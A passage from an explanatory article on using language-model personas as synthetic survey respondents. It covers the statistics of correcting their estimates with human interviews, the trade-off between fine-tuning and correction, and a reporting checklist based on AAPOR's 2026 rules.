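The weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 600 interviews, so the 10,000 personas add about as much precision as 100 more interviews. With the best weight, the estimate can't be less precise than one from the interviews alone, because setting λ = 0 leaves the personas out. In practice the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample, which slightly reduces precision if the personas predict people poorly.

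The possible gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the persona's answer and the person's. With unlimited personas, the effective sample size (the number of interviews that would give the same precision without personas) grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.71 would double the effective sample size, and one of 0.5 would increase it by a third. Peng and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 for digital twins and 0.15 for demographic personas, which would increase it by about 4% and 2%, respectively.

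### How much the correction gains

Krsteski and colleagues applied both versions of the correction to their three questions, with 100 human answers for each. The figures are averages over the questions. (Two of the published averages for the last column don't match the results behind them, so the table gives recalculated ones.)

| Method | Error, uncorrected | Error, weighted correction | Effective sample size, full correction | Effective sample size, weighted correction |
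|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 56% | 4.3% | −32% | +4.5% |
| Personas based on past answers | 51% | 5.4% | −36% | +6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | −37% | +1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on Pew questions | 86% | 3.5% | −43% | +1.6% |

As expected from the example, the full correction lost about a third of the value of the human answers. The weighted version gained a little on every question.

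Most of the fall in error from more than 50% to about 5% came from the 100 people's answers. The average weights on the synthetic answers were about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05, so the corrected estimates were mostly human averages. Results by model support this reading. Uncorrected errors on calories ranged from 3% to 360%, but after weighted correction they were all between 3.3% and 4.1%, whichever model and method had produced the synthetic answers.

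The gain in effective sample size is the better measure of what the personas contribute. The highest average gain for any method was 14%, on calories, which means 100 interviews gave the precision of 114. On a question about how much money people would want for joining a risky vaccine trial, the gain was under 2%. Replacing the model's predictions with people's own earlier answers to that question raised the effective sample size by 584%. The formula can therefore produce large gains when the predictions are good, but the models in this study predicted poorly.

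A correction can also make a subgroup's estimate less accurate, because it shifts every group's estimate by the same amount. Krsteski and colleagues examined seven groups in the diet survey. The error fell in six of them, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose among women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting each group separately would avoid this, but would require enough interviews in each. A group that makes up a tenth of the 500 people in the example has 50 members, and an estimate from their interviews alone would have a standard error of about 7 points.

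Correcting the overall estimate does not fix the individual synthetic answers, so it does not justify using the same data set to study how opinions relate to each other. Each new question also needs its own human answers. Study co-author Gligorić suggests concentrating interviews where the model is least confident, which could give more precision from the same number of interviews. The estimate then has to account for the uneven selection.

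### Fine-tuning or correction?

If human answers are scarce, a researcher has to choose between training the model on them and keeping them for the correction, because the same answers can't be used for both. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers from the diet survey between the two uses in different proportions and repeated the experiment 100 times.

| Share used for fine-tuning | Average error | Gain in effective sample size |
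|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 60% or more | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The error was lowest when 20% of the data was used for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. The paper recommends keeping most of the data, roughly 60% to 80%, for correction, but describes this as directional guidance because it comes from one survey.

Part of the pattern arises because each answer used for training leaves one fewer for the correction. The gains in the last column must be relative to the answers that remain, and they are very small. With 800 answers left, a gain of 0.3% gives the precision of about 802 interviews. If the researcher can ask all 1,000 people the question, averaging their answers is more precise than any of these splits.

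Fine-tuning makes more sense when the answers already exist from an earlier survey, or when the researcher wants a model for follow-up questions. In the second case, Krsteski and colleagues advise training on all the answers. Their results on new questions suggest that such a model would still need a human check before anyone relied on it.

### A reporting checklist

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its code in June 2026 to cover synthetic respondents. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers must identify AI-generated cases, give the number of human responses, and describe what the AI did. They should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created through AI. Under AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), they must also explain how they generated the answers.

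In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging any use of AI by four criteria: whether it measures the intended thing (validity), how well it does so (performance), whether results survive changes to the prompt or model (sensitivity), and whether repeated runs agree (reliability). The task force also warns against relying only on language models to evaluate language models' work. Cummins's results varied widely between set-ups, which is another reason to disclose every choice.

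The checklist combines these rules with the tests above.

| What to report | Failure it can detect | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of human and synthetic respondents | A margin of error that counts personas as people | AAPOR |
| Exact prompts, extraction method and share of unusable replies | Hidden refusals and misread answers | AAPOR |
| Model version, date, temperature and reasoning effort | Results that change when the developer updates the model | Cummins |
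| Every set-up tried | Selection of the most convenient result | Cummins |
| Results with other option orders, wordings and models | Answers that depend on the form of the prompt | Rothschild and colleagues |
| Agreement between repeated runs | Random answers that look like diverse opinions | Bang and colleagues |
| Accuracy of the same model without personas | Personas that add nothing | *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* |
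| Errors by group, before and after correction | Errors that cancel in the topline, and corrections that harm a group | Krsteski and colleagues |
| Selection of the human sample, the weight λ, and any overlap with training data | A correction that is too small, or less precise than the interviews alone | Krsteski and colleagues |
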